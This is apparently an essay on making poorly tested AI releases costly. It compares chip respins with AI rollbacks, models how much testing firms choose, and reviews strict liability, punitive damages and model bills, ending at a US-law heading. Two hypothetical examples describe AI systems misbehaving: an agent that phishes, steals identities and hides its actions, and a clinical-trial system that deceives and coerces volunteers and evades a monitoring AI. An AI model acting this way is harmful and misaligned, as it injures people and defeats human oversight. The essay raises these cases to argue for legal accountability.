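# Making poorly tested AI releases costly: liability, insurance, approval, recall and warranties compared with the chip respin

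## What a faulty chip costs its designer and what a faulty AI release costs its developer

Pre-deployment verification is the search for serious faults in an AI model before its release, by testing the model, analysing it and, for a few properties, proving how it will behave. How much of it a company does depends partly on what a missed fault would later cost the company. That cost is often small for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they run the models on their own servers and can usually restore an older version quickly. Strict liability, compulsory insurance, government approval, recall duties and warranties could each raise it. The opposing view is that release and repair should stay cheap.

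Chip designers already face a large cost of this kind, which comes from the way factories make chips and not from any law. A designer who misses a serious bug may have to pay for new manufacturing masks and wait months for corrected chips, so the designer tests heavily first. The cost acts as a forcing function, a feature of a situation that makes someone take a step they would otherwise skip. Evidence from the chip industry supports this account only in part.

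### From tape-out to respin

Engineers design a modern chip by writing code in a hardware description language, specifying how data should move through the circuit on each tick of its clock. Design software turns this code into logic gates and then into geometric shapes. Teams verify the design throughout this process, and *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two main methods. In simulation, a program feeds the design millions of random valid inputs and compares the outputs with a reference model. In formal verification, software either proves that a property holds for every possible input or produces a counterexample. Formal verification scales poorly to large designs, so teams use it for critical blocks and simulate the rest.

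Once the team has met its test targets and cleared its final checks, it sends the finished layout to the factory. This step is called the tape-out, and changes after it are expensive. The factory turns the layout into a mask set, the patterned plates it uses to print the design onto silicon layer by layer. *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, a 2022 SemiAnalysis article, compares the masks to stencils and counts more than 60 layers in the most advanced chips, each with its own mask.

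The first chips come back roughly two to four months after tape-out. (Wong and colleagues give 8 to 12 weeks in one place and 3 to 4 months for fabrication in another.) Engineers mount them on test boards and look for faults that did not show up in simulation. If they find a serious fault that they cannot work around, the chip needs a respin, in which they correct the design, the factory remakes some or all of the masks, and production of test chips starts again.

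### What a respin costs

SemiAnalysis estimated that a mask set cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for the 90 to 45 nanometre manufacturing generations, more than $1 million at 28 nanometres and more than $10 million at 7, and was heading for about $40 million at 3. Smaller numbers mean newer generations. Wong and colleagues put a single advanced mask set at tens of millions of dollars in 2026. That matches the other estimates but is weak confirmation, because it also comes from SemiAnalysis.

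The delay often does more damage than the expense of new masks. SemiAnalysis estimated that each revision takes a few months, including making new masks and wafers and packaging the chips. Its main example was Intel's server chip Sapphire Rapids, which had gone through 12 versions by mid-2022 and still wasn't ready to ship in volume. Intel sells so many chips that the masks were a minor expense, but the delay damaged its position against competitors. Wong and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars in the current rush for AI hardware. Startups are much less able to absorb the expense or the delay. SemiAnalysis had worked with several that designed a 7-nanometre chip and took it through tape-out for $50 million to $75 million in total. A second mask set at more than $10 million would be a serious setback for such a company, and a long enough delay could put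 it out of business.

Many bugs cost far less than this. Engineers work around some of them by changing the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. They can fix others by remaking only a few masks. To allow this, designers scatter spare cells across the chip, which a later correction can connect by changing a little of the metal wiring. A major revision usually needs a full mask set and a fresh round of verification. So the designer can't be sure beforehand whether fixing a missed bug will take some firmware work or tens of millions of dollars and half a year.

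Some large firms also plan for as many as four respins, according to Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys, in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Big technology companies that design chips for their own use often budget for respins from the start.

### How much testing goes with that cost

Verification takes nearer half of a chip project's time than 70%, according to the industry's best-known survey of it. The 70% figure, which people quote most often, is for the share of effort, and Wong and colleagues repeat it as an upper bound. Harry Foster, who leads the survey, warned in Siemens' *Part 3* (2022), a post on its results, that no credible source supports the number. He thought engineers had read it so often that they would repeat it if asked directly about effort.

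Verification's share looks smaller again when measured in money. Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports an estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies that put verification at about $154 million of the $725 million total. That is 21%, or 37% excluding the $314 million for software. The share is probably more useful than the total, because the total assumes a large chip from a company that owns no earlier designs and licenses none, which is true of almost no company, and SemiAnalysis has disputed high design-cost estimates of this sort.

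Staffing shows the change over time more clearly. The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) found that the average peak number of verification engineers on a project for a chip with fixed circuits rose from 4.8 in 2007 to 11.4 in 2020, while the number of design engineers rose from 7.8 to 10.3. Firms put most of their extra people into finding bugs while masks were getting more expensive, though designs were also getting harder.

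Siemens ran the latest edition of the survey with the Wilson Research Group. It sells verification software, so it has some interest in verification looking difficult. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), published on Siemens' training site for verification engineers, reports 604 qualified participants, of whom 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits and 284 on reprogrammable ones. Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were late. First-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version could go into production without a respin, was reported by 5% of the fixed-circuit projects, compared with 14.4% in 2024, according to Foster in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

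Five percent of 320 is about 16 people. Even so, sampling error on a figure like that is only two or three percentage points, so chance alone doesn't explain the fall. A change in who answered might explain some of it, since the 2026 participants came heavily from processor and AI-accelerator projects. Comparisons with older editions are shakier. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* dates a change in recruitment to 2024, from industry mailing lists to a commercial sample provider, and recommends comparing 2026 with 2024 but treating exact comparisons with 2007–2022 cautiously. (Oddly, Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a 2024 sample drawn from industry lists, which doesn't fit that account.)

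First-silicon success stayed between 30% and 33% from 2010 to 2020, apart from 26% in 2018, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. Mask sets for the newest chips became many times more expensive over roughly the same years, but the success rate did not rise. It has fallen since then, and Foster declines to name a single cause. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* offers one possible explanation, which is that failures increasingly come from interactions. A finished product can fail under real workloads even when every block has passed its tests and the software has booted on an emulator.

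Failure is expensive for chip designers and they test heavily, yet nearly all of their first attempts need another spin. They would presumably do worse with less testing, but the survey can't show how much worse. First-silicon success is also an imperfect measure of care, because a firm that has budgeted for four respins may sensibly tape out early to start testing real chips. The designer usually finds the fault in its own laboratory, so a failed first chip delays the product but seldom reaches a customer or harms anyone outside the firm.

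### Chips that designers can fix without new masks

The chip industry also makes a product that is much cheaper to fix, the field-programmable gate array (FPGA). The factory makes this chip in a general form, and an engineering team then configures it by loading a file. If the team finds a logic bug, it can load a corrected file without new masks or another factory run. If teams test because failure is expensive, FPGA teams should test less before they first try a design on hardware.

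FPGA teams traditionally got their designs to the lab as soon as possible and sorted out problems there, according to a Siemens post on its 2016 survey. Many teams still rely mainly on lab testing, according to Verification Academy's *Raising the Bar in Mission-Critical Verification*, which calls the habit a holdover from simpler designs. The table compares the two kinds of project, using effort figures from Foster and outcomes from Foster and Verification Academy.

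| | Chips with fixed circuits | FPGAs |
|---|---|---|
| Project time spent on verification, 2020 | 56% | 51% |
| Verification engineers at project peak, 2020 | 11.4 | 4 |
| Design engineers at project peak, 2020 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No respin (fixed) or no serious bug in production (FPGA), 2020 | 32% | 17% |
| The same, 2024 | 14% | 13% |

The differences in effort point the way the forcing-function story predicts, but I would be wrong to lean on them.

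The gap in project time is five percentage points, down from eleven in 2014. The gap in headcount is much wider, but project size accounts for most of it. Fixed-circuit projects with fewer than a million logic gates had 4.7 verification engineers and 5.1 designers at their peak, almost the same as the average FPGA project.

The outcome rows measure different things. Siemens' *Part 2* (2022) explains that FPGA projects have no equivalent of the spin count, so the survey asks them how many non-trivial bugs escaped into production. A fixed chip can go through three spins and still ship without bugs, whereas an escaped FPGA bug is already in a product. The near tie in 2024 is therefore misleading. The FPGA result is arguably worse, because 87% of projects let at least one non-trivial bug into production and 60% let through two or more.

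Other differences also complicate the comparison. Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule* reports that in the 2024 survey, 84% of fixed-circuit projects included embedded processors and 83% had security features, compared with 65% and 62% of FPGA projects. Both add to the testing required. Safety standards add to it too, but they applied to more FPGA projects (63%) than fixed-circuit projects (44%). Repairing an FPGA can also be expensive, because once a technician opens a military or aerospace system to update the chip, the whole system needs validating again.

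The cost of repair can't explain why FPGA teams went from 2.6 verification engineers at peak in 2012 to 4 in 2020, since fixing an FPGA still meant loading a new file. Semiconductor Engineering's *Trends In FPGA Verification Effort And Technology Adoption* attributes the change to growing complexity, and places FPGA practice in 2020 about seven years behind practice for fixed chips. Cheap repair may be why FPGA teams started late. The extra testing seems to have been worth doing. In Foster's 2020 data, 62% of FPGA projects with no serious escapes measured how much of their code the tests had exercised, compared with 52% of projects with escapes.

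### What it costs to replace a hosted model

A hosted AI model is much more like an FPGA than a fixed chip. The developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, on its own servers, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. When the developer changes what runs on the servers, every user gets the change without having to ship anything back.

The cheapest repair is to change the model's standing instructions or add a filter that blocks certain requests and answers, which can take hours. The next cheapest is a rollback, in which the developer sends users' requests to an earlier version whose weights it still has. This is also quick if enough servers are free. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days in April 2025. If the developer wants to keep the new model, it can train it further to remove the fault, which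 may take days or weeks while the old version serves customers. The developer would have to repeat the main training run only if none of these repairs could fix the fault. That takes months and can cost more than a mask set, which makes it the closest equivalent to a full respin and gives developers strong reasons to patch instead.

Developers generally don't publish what a rollback costs them. The direct expense is staff time and some computing power for retraining and retesting. Business customers who had adjusted their products to the withdrawn version have to adjust them back, and some may complain or leave. The largest cost is probably lost sales, if the new model was well ahead of the old one and competitors have something better. In that case a rollback is somewhat like a late chip, except that the developer still earns money from the old model, while a chip designer waiting for a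 respin has no new product to sell. The original training bill doesn't count, because the developer has spent that money whether or not the model is faulty.

The repair may be cheap, but it is incomplete. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, stays in circulation after its developer withdraws it. Replacing a hosted model does not undo harm the faulty version has already done. Much of that harm falls on users and third parties, so it may never appear in the developer's accounts.

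### What a substitute would have to copy

A respin's cost has six features that bear on whether law or contract could reproduce it:

- It falls on the firm that chose to release the design.
- The fault itself sets it off, without a lawsuit or an investigation.
- It is near certain once a fault is serious and has no workaround.
- It comes within months.
- Its size is roughly known in advance, and the firm can usually pay it.
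- It is hard to pass on to anyone else.

The proposed mechanisms reproduce different parts of this list. Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm its model caused, without proof of carelessness. Compulsory insurance would require the developer to insure against such claims, which would provide money to pay them and give an insurer a reason to price the risk. An approval gate would forbid release until an authority had cleared the model, or allow it only if the authority did not object. A recall duty would require the developer to withdraw, disable or repair a released model that proved seriously faulty. A warranty would be the developer's own promise to its customers about the model's performance, with a remedy if the model fell short.

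## How an expected cost changes the amount of testing

A small model of how a company decides how much to test shows where the six features of a respin's cost come from and how much each one matters. Its figures are round numbers for illustration, not estimates of any real company's costs.

### The cheapest amount of testing

Suppose a firm spends v on testing before a release. With no testing at all, the chance of a serious fault is p₀. Testing lowers it to p₀·exp(−v/k), where k stands for how expensive faults are to find. Each further k dollars of testing removes about 63% of the chance that remains. A fault that gets through costs the firm C, so its total expected cost is

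v + p₀·C·exp(−v/k)

One more dollar of testing lowers the second term by (p₀C/k)·exp(−v/k). The firm should keep testing until that saving falls to exactly one dollar, which happens at

v = k·ln(p₀C/k)

This holds if p₀C is greater than k. Otherwise even the first dollar of testing saves less than a dollar, and the cheapest choice is not to test. When the firm does test, the remaining chance of a fault is k/C.

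The table uses p₀ = 0.9 and k = $20 million.

| What a fault costs the firm | Weight today | Testing | Chance of a fault that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback, $1 million | $1 million | none | 90% |
| Damages of $1 billion, paid one time in ten, five years later | about $50 million | about $16 million | 40% |
| Respin, $100 million | $100 million | about $30 million | 20% |
| Damages of $1 billion, certain and immediate | $1 billion | about $76 million | 2% |

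If a rollback costs $1 million, the first dollar of testing would save the firm less than five cents. That dollar would not pay for itself unless a rollback cost more than about $22 million, so doubling or tripling the $1 million cost would not change how much the firm tests.

The damages in the second row are ten times the cost of the respin but count only half as much in the firm's decision. The firm expects to pay them one time in ten, and at a discount rate of 15% a year, a dollar due in five years is worth about 50 cents today. Because the amount of testing depends on the logarithm of the cost, each halving of the cost reduces testing by about $14 million, until none is left. The low chance of payment reduces the $76 million of testing in the last row by $46 million, and the delay reduces it by another $14 million.

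Software engineers have had this formula since around 1980, when the reliability researchers Goel and Okumoto used it to decide when to stop testing a program. In their version, as described in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009), C is the extra cost of fixing a fault after release rather than during testing. If a developer can repair a hosted model as cheaply after release as before, C is close to zero, and so is the amount of testing the formula gives. *Sell First, Fix Later*, a study of software patching, reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. A patch costs about the same however many copies it repairs, so the vendor releases software with more bugs than a comparable maker of physical goods would, and spends more on repairs afterwards.

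### Charging for each fault or for each release

Now suppose a government charges $40 million for every release, good or bad. The firm's total cost rises by $40 million however much it spends on testing. Another dollar of testing saves the same amount as before, so the best v is unchanged. A firm that faces only a $1 million rollback still does no testing.

The fee does change whether the firm releases a product. With a respin-sized cost per fault, the firm's best plan costs it $30 million in testing and $20 million in expected faults, so it releases any product it expects to bring in more than $50 million. The fee raises that threshold to $90 million. Products worth between $50 million and $90 million are not released, including the sound ones, and the rest get no more testing than before. A cost per fault also stops some releases, but it gives the firm a reason to test the others.

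Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, describes these two effects as changes in the level of care and the level of activity. Care is how cautiously someone acts on each occasion, and activity is how often they act. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, Shavell (2005) writes that a firm that pays for all the harm it causes has the right incentive for both. A flat release fee affects only the level of activity.

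Two qualifications apply. First, a firm might avoid fees by bundling several updates into one release. More could then go wrong with that release, which might justify more testing. Second, a fee could vary with risk instead of being flat. Shavell discusses a tax equal to the expected harm, which would reward testing because the tax would fall as the risk fell. But the state would have to measure how much a firm's testing had lowered the risk, and for AI models that is much of the difficulty.

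### Where the six features come from

The C in the model is the cost as the firm weighs it when it decides how much to test. For a cost that may never come, or comes late, that weight is roughly

C = share the firm bears × chance of paying × amount ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the yearly discount rate and t the delay in years. Shavell's own version, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), multiplies the harm by the chance of a lawsuit and caps it at the firm's assets. A respin does well on every term.

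**The cost has to fall on the firm that chose to release.** A firm minimising its own costs leaves out those that fall on others. This is a problem for AI because models often reach the public through other companies. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to several competing firms, which bear the cost when the AI makes errors. The provider gains from safety only through the access fees it negotiates, so it doesn't capture the full benefit and may invest too little. The analysis covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from Shavell's work that any party able to reduce the harm will tend to underinvest if the rules don't expose it to the cost.

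**The fault itself triggers the cost.** A chip needs a respin because it doesn't work, whereas courts and investigators can make mistakes about which AI releases are faulty. Suppose courts make developers pay after 10% of faulty releases but also after 5% of sound ones. Making a faulty release sound then lowers the chance of paying by only five percentage points. When the firm decides how much to test, the $1 billion in damages therefore counts as about $25 million instead of $50 million, and spending on testing falls from $16 million to about $2 million. The flat release fee is the extreme case, in which faulty and sound releases cost the firm the same.

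**It is near certain.** Courts could in principle make up for a low chance of payment with larger awards. Shavell shows that if firms pay only with probability q, damages of 1/q times the harm restore the incentive. At a 10% chance of payment, the $1 billion harm would require damages of $10 billion, or about $20 billion to offset the delay as well.

The cost of a respin comes within months. A six-month wait lowers the present value of a $100 million respin to about $93 million, which reduces spending on testing by only $1.4 million. A five-year wait would halve the present value.

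**The firm knows roughly how large the cost would be and can pay it.** A firm with too few assets to pay the damages, called judgment-proof, has no reason to consider damages beyond what it can lose. A firm that underestimates the harm also tests too little, even if it could pay. Unpredictable awards are a separate problem because they expose firms to risk. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that the risk from court errors discourages entry and innovation. They suggest that safety standards could reduce this risk if complying with them lowered or, in some situations, removed a firm's liability.

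**The cost is hard to pass on.** The firm's incentive to test weakens only if someone else pays when a fault happens. For example, if a supplier or insurer covered 60% of a $100 million respin without asking about testing, the firm would cut its spending on testing from $30 million to about $12 million. The firm can also recover the expected cost from its customers by raising prices in advance, but this doesn't weaken the incentive, because it collects the higher price whether or not a fault occurs and still saves the full C by avoiding one.

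### The right cost is the harm to others

A faulty first chip seldom harms outsiders, so its cost to the designer is close to its cost to society, and no law is needed to align the two. A faulty AI release can harm people whom the developer never pays. Economists call such harm an externality, and they say that a rule internalises it by making the firm bear its cost. Society wants to minimise the sum of testing costs and expected harm. A firm that must pay damages equal to the harm minimises the same sum, so it chooses the right amount of testing. It tests too little if damages are lower than the harm and, as Shavell stresses, too much if they are higher.

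Setting the charge for a faulty AI release at the cost of a respin would therefore be a mistake. Suppose two AI models each cost $1 million to roll back, but a fault would do $1 billion of harm to others in the first and $10 million in the second. The first should get about $76 million of testing. The second should get none, because at these prices testing costs more than the harm it prevents. A respin-sized charge of $100 million would lead to about $30 million of testing for each. The first would still have $200 million of expected harm, and the $30 million spent on the second would avoid only about $8 million in losses.

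A fixed charge falls furthest short of the harm when the harm is largest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls for liability that makes firms bear tail risks (rare but extreme losses), so that reckless developers don't outcompete careful ones. Unlike the cost of a respin, a payment for such a loss would be rare, hard to estimate and possibly too large for the firm to pay.

### Liability compared with safety regulation

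If liability is too weak, the state can instead require a certain level of care directly. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two on four grounds:

- whether firms or the authority know more about the risk
- whether firms could pay for the harm
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Liability works well if firms know their own risks better than a regulator does, because each firm can then adjust its care to the danger it poses. Regulation works better if firms couldn't pay the damages or probably wouldn't be sued.

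The companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both generally has an advantage. In the 1983 working paper's numerical example, firms would each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how the figures are distributed, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best such standard requires $86.12 of spending on care, which is too much for the safer firms and too little for the more dangerous ones.

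If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone does better than the $86.12 standard. Liability combined with a lower standard of $70 does best. The lower standard affects only the firms that pose the least danger, because the rest already spend more than that for fear of a lawsuit. If firms have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, liability is too weak to add anything to the $86.12 standard. The case for a standard is stronger in an extension of the model where the regulator knows about a danger that firms underestimate.

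AI seems to fall between these cases. A developer usually knows its own model better than an outside authority does, which favours liability. But victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular model, and the worst harms could exceed any company's assets, which favours rules. Liability has the advantage of costing nothing to administer until someone is harmed, but Shavell cites estimates that the system then spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

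### Where the model could mislead

The biggest assumption is that testing finds faults. If faults are very expensive to find, k is large and even a large C has no effect. For example, if k is $90 million or more, the firm would do no testing to avoid a $100 million respin. Some faults may also escape every test the firm has. Suppose these faults account for 30 percentage points of the original 90% fault rate. The firm then spends $22 million on testing instead of $30 million, and half of its releases are still faulty. A higher C would lead to some more testing but could never bring the fault rate below 30%.

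The smooth curve is also a guess. It assumes that each round of testing is as effective as the last, which is false if later tests mostly repeat earlier ones. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) analyses this problem for release decisions that depend on how many tests a model passes. A developer also can't know the shape of the curve beforehand. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that the chance of meeting a new kind of failure falls towards zero as testing continues, but without further assumptions it could stay high for a very long time. Their method uses the failures found so far to compute an upper limit on that chance. The developer stops testing once the limit falls below a chosen threshold, which still depends on the cost of a fault.

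The illustrative numbers fit the chip industry badly. They give a 20% chance of a respin, but in Foster's surveys the rate was about 70% for most of the 2010s and 95% in 2026. If a respin cost $100 million, a 70% chance would require k to be about $70 million, and the firm would spend only about $18 million on testing. Either faults are much harder to find than in the example, or a typical respin costs much less than $100 million.

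The calculation also leaves out time. If every dollar spent on testing also delays the release enough to lose a dollar of sales, the firm facing a respin cuts its testing from $30 million to $16 million, as it would if the respin cost half as much. A race between developers could therefore cancel much of any new penalty's effect on testing.

Some results are less intuitive in models where the vendor also chooses when to release software and how much to patch it. *Patching the Cloud* finds that a vendor who hosts its software bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves, but does best by releasing earlier and with more defects. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, because users would gain from having the product sooner.

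## Strict liability for harm caused by AI

The most direct way to make a developer take into account the harm its model does to other people is to make it pay for that harm. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already does this in part. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American tort law covers AI developers by default. A developer may have to pay if its system injures someone or damages property and the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it could have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care.

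In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) treats AI risk as an externality and argues that liability should be the main tool of AI policy. He compares AI risk with climate change, where a tax on carbon dioxide makes sense because economists can estimate the damage each ton adds, but nobody can trace a particular loss to a particular emission. Outsiders can't easily put a price on the risk created by a decision inside an AI lab, but once harm happens they can often trace it to one system and the companies behind it. Weil would therefore make developers pay for harm after it occurs and let them work out beforehand how to avoid it.

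### What negligence leaves out

Courts usually ask narrow questions about reasonable care. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts in AI cases to check whether a developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knows about making one safe.

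In the testing model from the previous section, suppose a fault would do $1 billion of harm and courts deciding negligence accept the industry's usual $30 million of testing as reasonable care. A developer that spends $30 million then owes nothing, so it stops there, leaving a 20% chance of the fault and $200 million of expected harm to other people. Under strict liability, if the developer were certain to pay for any harm immediately, it would spend about $76 million on testing and the chance of the fault would fall to 2%. A court could get the same result under negligence by requiring $76 million of testing, but it would have to know how well testing works. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for safety methods that nobody uses yet.

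Negligence can lead to more testing than strict liability if payment is unlikely. When the developer expects to pay the $1 billion only one time in ten, five years later, strict liability leads it to spend $16 million on testing and expect another $20 million in damages, for a total of $36 million. Under negligence, it can avoid that $36 million by doing the $30 million of testing that the standard requires, so it does nearly twice as much testing. But this assumes that victims are as likely to win under either rule. If having to prove carelessness halves their chance, ignoring the standard costs the developer only about $22 million in total, so it does that and spends about $2 million on testing.

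Much therefore depends on how hard it is to prove carelessness, and Weil gives an example where it may be impossible. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides its actions, so even a careful user wouldn't notice. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft.

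Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would close this gap with a narrow form of strict liability. The developer would be liable if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. Some torts depend on a state of mind, so the bill would let a court presume that the system had the state of mind the court would infer in a human who acted the same way. The developer could rebut that presumption.

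*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes easing the burden of proof without giving up negligence, through a malfunction doctrine borrowed from product liability law. If a model acts much as a human criminal would, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. I think this answers much of Weil's complaint about proof. It helps less when a developer follows every established practice and still releases something dangerous, because the developer may persuade the jury that it took reasonable care.

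### Whether AI development is abnormally dangerous

American courts already apply strict liability to a short list of activities they call abnormally dangerous. A person hit by rubble from blasting or bitten by a neighbour's pet tiger can recover damages however careful the other party was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* uses these examples to explain the two main conditions, that the activity is uncommon and that it creates large risks for others even when done carefully.

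Frontier development arguably meets both conditions. Only a few companies do it, and Weil's point that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe implies that care alone does not remove the risk. Courts also weigh an activity's value to society, which counts against applying the doctrine here. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it could conceivably apply, but they note that courts are quite hesitant to add to the list of activities it covers and typically refuse to apply strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control. That refusal seems a more serious obstacle for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A legislature could avoid both problems by writing strict liability into a statute.

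### Charging for near misses

Strict liability does little about a catastrophe so large that it would bankrupt the developer or leave no working court to hear the case. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such cases. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, by having courts add punitive damages for the larger risk when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. Courts normally award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish and deter.

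Weil imagines a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from the humans in charge and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug badly injures 100 participants.

- Each participant suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million.
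- The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average.
- The expected harm from that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
- Each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

The company pays $2.01 billion. Compensation alone would have been too small to justify any testing in the model from the previous section.

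This example leaves out that the company pays only if the near miss happens. Suppose that, when it deployed the system, there was a 10% chance of this sort of limited failure and no other failure would have led to an award. It would then expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs everyone else $2 billion. By Shavell's rule for harms that often go uncompensated, the award should be ten times as large, or $20 billion, which may be more than the company has. Near-miss awards therefore work best when near misses are common compared with catastrophes. Weil concedes that the threat of punitive damages will not restrain developers much if they don't expect near misses. Developers might also find cheap ways to prevent the small harms without reducing the risk of the large one.

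The $2 billion also depends on the 0.2%. A jury that put the chance at 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem but replies that regulators face it too, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict a rule should be. A jury would at least know how the system had failed. The comparison with regulation seems right, but it doesn't make the award easier for a developer to predict.

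Existing law is a further obstacle. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and few AI developers will have shown either. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. The limit on the size of awards is harder to remove because it comes from the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be lawful. Nine times the $10 million in compensation is $90 million, less than a twentieth of the award in the example. Weil's proposal has some support in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times compensation, partly because of the harm that the defendant's scheme could have done. But a court would have to extend that decision a long way to cover a 0.2% chance of losing $1 trillion.

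### Two model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted two bills for legislatures to adopt. The first, which Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises, would apply strict liability to frontier developers when their models cause catastrophic harm. Any one of the following would count, either in a single event or in total over any 12 months:

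- 100 or more deaths
- serious injury to 500 or more people
- $1 billion or more in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train and that are powerful enough to cause harm on this scale. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or even a defect. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. If several frontier developers helped develop the model, they would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then split it according to how much each contributed to the harm. Users and companies that only deploy or distribute the model would be exempt.

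A developer that releases a model's weights would remain responsible for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that others have modified. This would attach a lasting cost to a release that the developer can't take back. It might also lead some developers to stop releasing weights, since they would be responsible for uses they can't monitor.

The thresholds exclude both ordinary accidents and near misses. Weil's clinical trial, with 100 people injured and $10 million of harm, would fall far below them. The bill leaves existing claims in place for smaller harms, but it adds strict liability only for rare events, some of which would cost more than the developer could pay. A large developer could pay $1 billion but might not be able to pay for a disaster a hundred times worse, and the bill as summarised has nothing like Weil's awards, which would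 make developers pay for that risk in advance.

The companion bill, Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no such thresholds. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, even when customers use the model only over the internet. The victim would have to show that the model was defective, and distributors and deployers could share liability if their own conduct helped cause the harm. The bill's coverage also depends less on training compute, because it includes anyone who develops, maintains or controls a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

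The companion bill deals with testing much more directly. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether the developer's pre-deployment testing was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. Relevant testing includes attempts by independent testers to make the model misbehave, trials of its controls under realistic conditions, and fresh tests after any change that materially increases its capabilities. Developers would have to keep their testing records for at least six years, and if they couldn't produce them, the court could assume the records would have counted against them. This makes the bill more like negligence law than like the first bill. Good testing would count in a developer's favour even if it missed a fault, but the developer would depend on judges and juries to recognise it.

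### The law in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and a victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

The victim must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. A court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to obey a court order to disclose evidence.

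A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A substantial update can also count as a new product, which could bring an older model under the new rules. The developer of a hosted model that changes every few weeks can therefore still become liable for defects that arise after launch, which gives it a reason to repair the model quickly as well as to test it.

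The directive falls well short of what Weil wants in two respects. First, manufacturers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can remove that defence for some products. Strict liability should also push developers to look for faults that nobody yet knows how to find. Second, the directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and loss of personal data files. A company could not use it to recover its losses after an AI agent broke into its systems. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which contrasts sharply with the five-year rule in the first Future of Life Institute bill.

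### The law and the bills in the United States

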